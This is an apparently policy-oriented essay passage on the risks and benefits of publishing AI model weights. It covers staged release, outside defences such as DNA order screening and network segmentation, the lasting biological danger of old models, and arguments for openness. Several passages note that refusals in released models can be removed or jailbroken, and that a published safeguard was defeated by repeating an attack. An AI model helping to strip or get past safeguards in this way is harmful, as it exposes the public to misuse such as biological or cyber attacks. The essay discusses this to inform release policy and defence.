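The comparison with an older model gives better protection if new methods would help the older model as much as the new one. It is most convincing when the two are similar in size and training, and least convincing when the new model has a new kind of ability. A developer can leave a wide margin for surprises and keep attacking its own model after release. If the developer finds a better method, it can't recall the weights, but it can warn governments and software companies what to prepare for.

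### Releasing in stages

A developer can give up the last move in stages. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Mira Murati, who worked at OpenAI at the time, now runs Thinking Machines, which plans to widen access only as far as the evidence supports. The stages can include monitored access to a hosted model, retraining on the company's own servers, and early access for vetted defenders.

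Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a staged release. On 5 November the company offered the new model on its own servers, where customers could use and retrain it. It planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety tests.

During the hosted stage, the company can see how real customers misuse the model and can still repair it or cancel the release of its weights. A week is enough to find an obvious flaw but hardly enough to learn what people will do with a model over years. Attackers who expect the weights to become public also have a reason to wait, since anything they try on the hosted version could lead to a repair. A longer stage would reveal more but would also make defenders wait longer for a model they could run themselves.

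### Defences outside the model

Attackers can keep an old model unchanged, but defenders can still protect what it might be used to attack. For example, software makers can run the published model on their own software and fix the flaws it finds, much as a face recogniser's developer could download Fawkes and train against it.

Some harmful projects also need something besides the model. A person who learns how to alter a virus still needs its DNA, and may have to order it from a company that synthesises DNA. The company can check the customer and compare the order with known dangerous sequences, and it can improve both checks long after a model's release. Banks can likewise delay unusual payments, whether a person or a language model wrote the scam message. These checks work without recognising the model or jailbreak behind an attempt, so a new way to remove refusals doesn't defeat them.

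Lee (2026) of the security company Cisco Talos warns in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* that AI will keep finding flaws that are difficult or practically impossible to fix. Lee recommends limiting the damage by dividing networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others, and by watching traffic for attacks.

*Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) gives a deeper reason to expect flaws to remain. Whether something is a flaw can depend on what a program is for and who should be allowed to do what, and no program states this perfectly. Modern programs also depend on systems run by other organisations that don't share their code, so nobody can check the whole system. Saxe adds that even repairing every flaw would not stop all cyberattacks.

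DNA order screening can also fail because a list of known dangerous sequences may not catch a new design. In September 2025 researchers used Evo2, an open AI model trained on the DNA of many species, to design a virus that infects bacteria. The virus was fitter than a natural one of the same type. Screening also protects little if an attacker can order from a company that doesn't screen, just as an attacker can still use the weakest model when most others have strong safeguards.

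Outside defences therefore don't give defenders a permanent last move either. The old model is fixed, but attackers using it can choose another target, add new tools or switch to a newer model. Defenders and attackers again compete on speed, as they do with hosted models, but this is still better for defenders than being unable to respond.

### Dangers that may not fade

*You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026) makes the pessimistic argument that nobody makes old models safer when safety methods improve. Mcmurchie expects that in 2035 anyone will be able to jailbreak Claude Fable 5.2 easily, and that some of its abilities, above all in biology, will be as deadly as they are now. Future progress in safety may not undo the spread of dangerous abilities that developers have already released.

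Part of this depends on the weights being public. Anthropic can retire Fable 5.2 or put a guard built in 2035 in front of it. Mcmurchie accepts that the worry is really about an open model of similar ability, which he expects to appear in 2027.

The harm a model can do depends on the world as well as the model. A model's hacking skills become less useful as people repair and replace software, but hospitals and factories may keep the same software for many years, so the danger may last longer there.

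Biological knowledge doesn't expire in this way. Better screening, earlier detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines could make it harder to use, but people have to build these defences, and working with DNA may get easier in the meantime. Mcmurchie's argument is therefore strongest for biology. The evidence for filtering is also best there, so developers have the most reason to leave biological knowledge out of a model.

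People who favour release also argue that an old model matters less as others advance. The old model does become less dangerous if defenders use better models to fix software or detect outbreaks. But if attackers just have better models to choose from, the old one can still do everything it could before. It no longer adds much to the total danger only because the danger from other models has grown. In that case, its developer can reasonably say that withdrawing it would change little, but not that the release has become harmless.

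### The case for publishing weights

Keeping weights private also has drawbacks. Thinking Machines argues that every model carries the assumptions of the people who trained it, and that outsiders can examine and change those assumptions only if they have the weights. If all strong models were closed, a few companies would hold most of the knowledge of how to train and run them, and everyone else would find it harder to understand or govern the technology. Transformer adds that open models give startups, teachers and governments tools they might otherwise be unable to use.

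A developer may also achieve little by keeping its model closed, because an attacker could use another company's open model instead. Sophie notes in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* that Meta, long the strongest supporter of open weights, has kept its most capable recent model closed while Chinese companies continue to publish theirs. The availability of other models is a strong reason to publish when those models are equally dangerous, but a weak one when the new model would be the first of its kind, because no other developer has yet irreversibly released a comparable one.

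Defenders as well as attackers benefit when they can run a capable model on private data, study its failures and adapt it to their own systems. This access also helps researchers test safeguards. TAR's developers published the protected model, which allowed Qi and colleagues to discover that repeating an attack could defeat the safeguard. If nobody else had been able to test it, other companies might have relied on a safeguard that failed on the second or third attempt.
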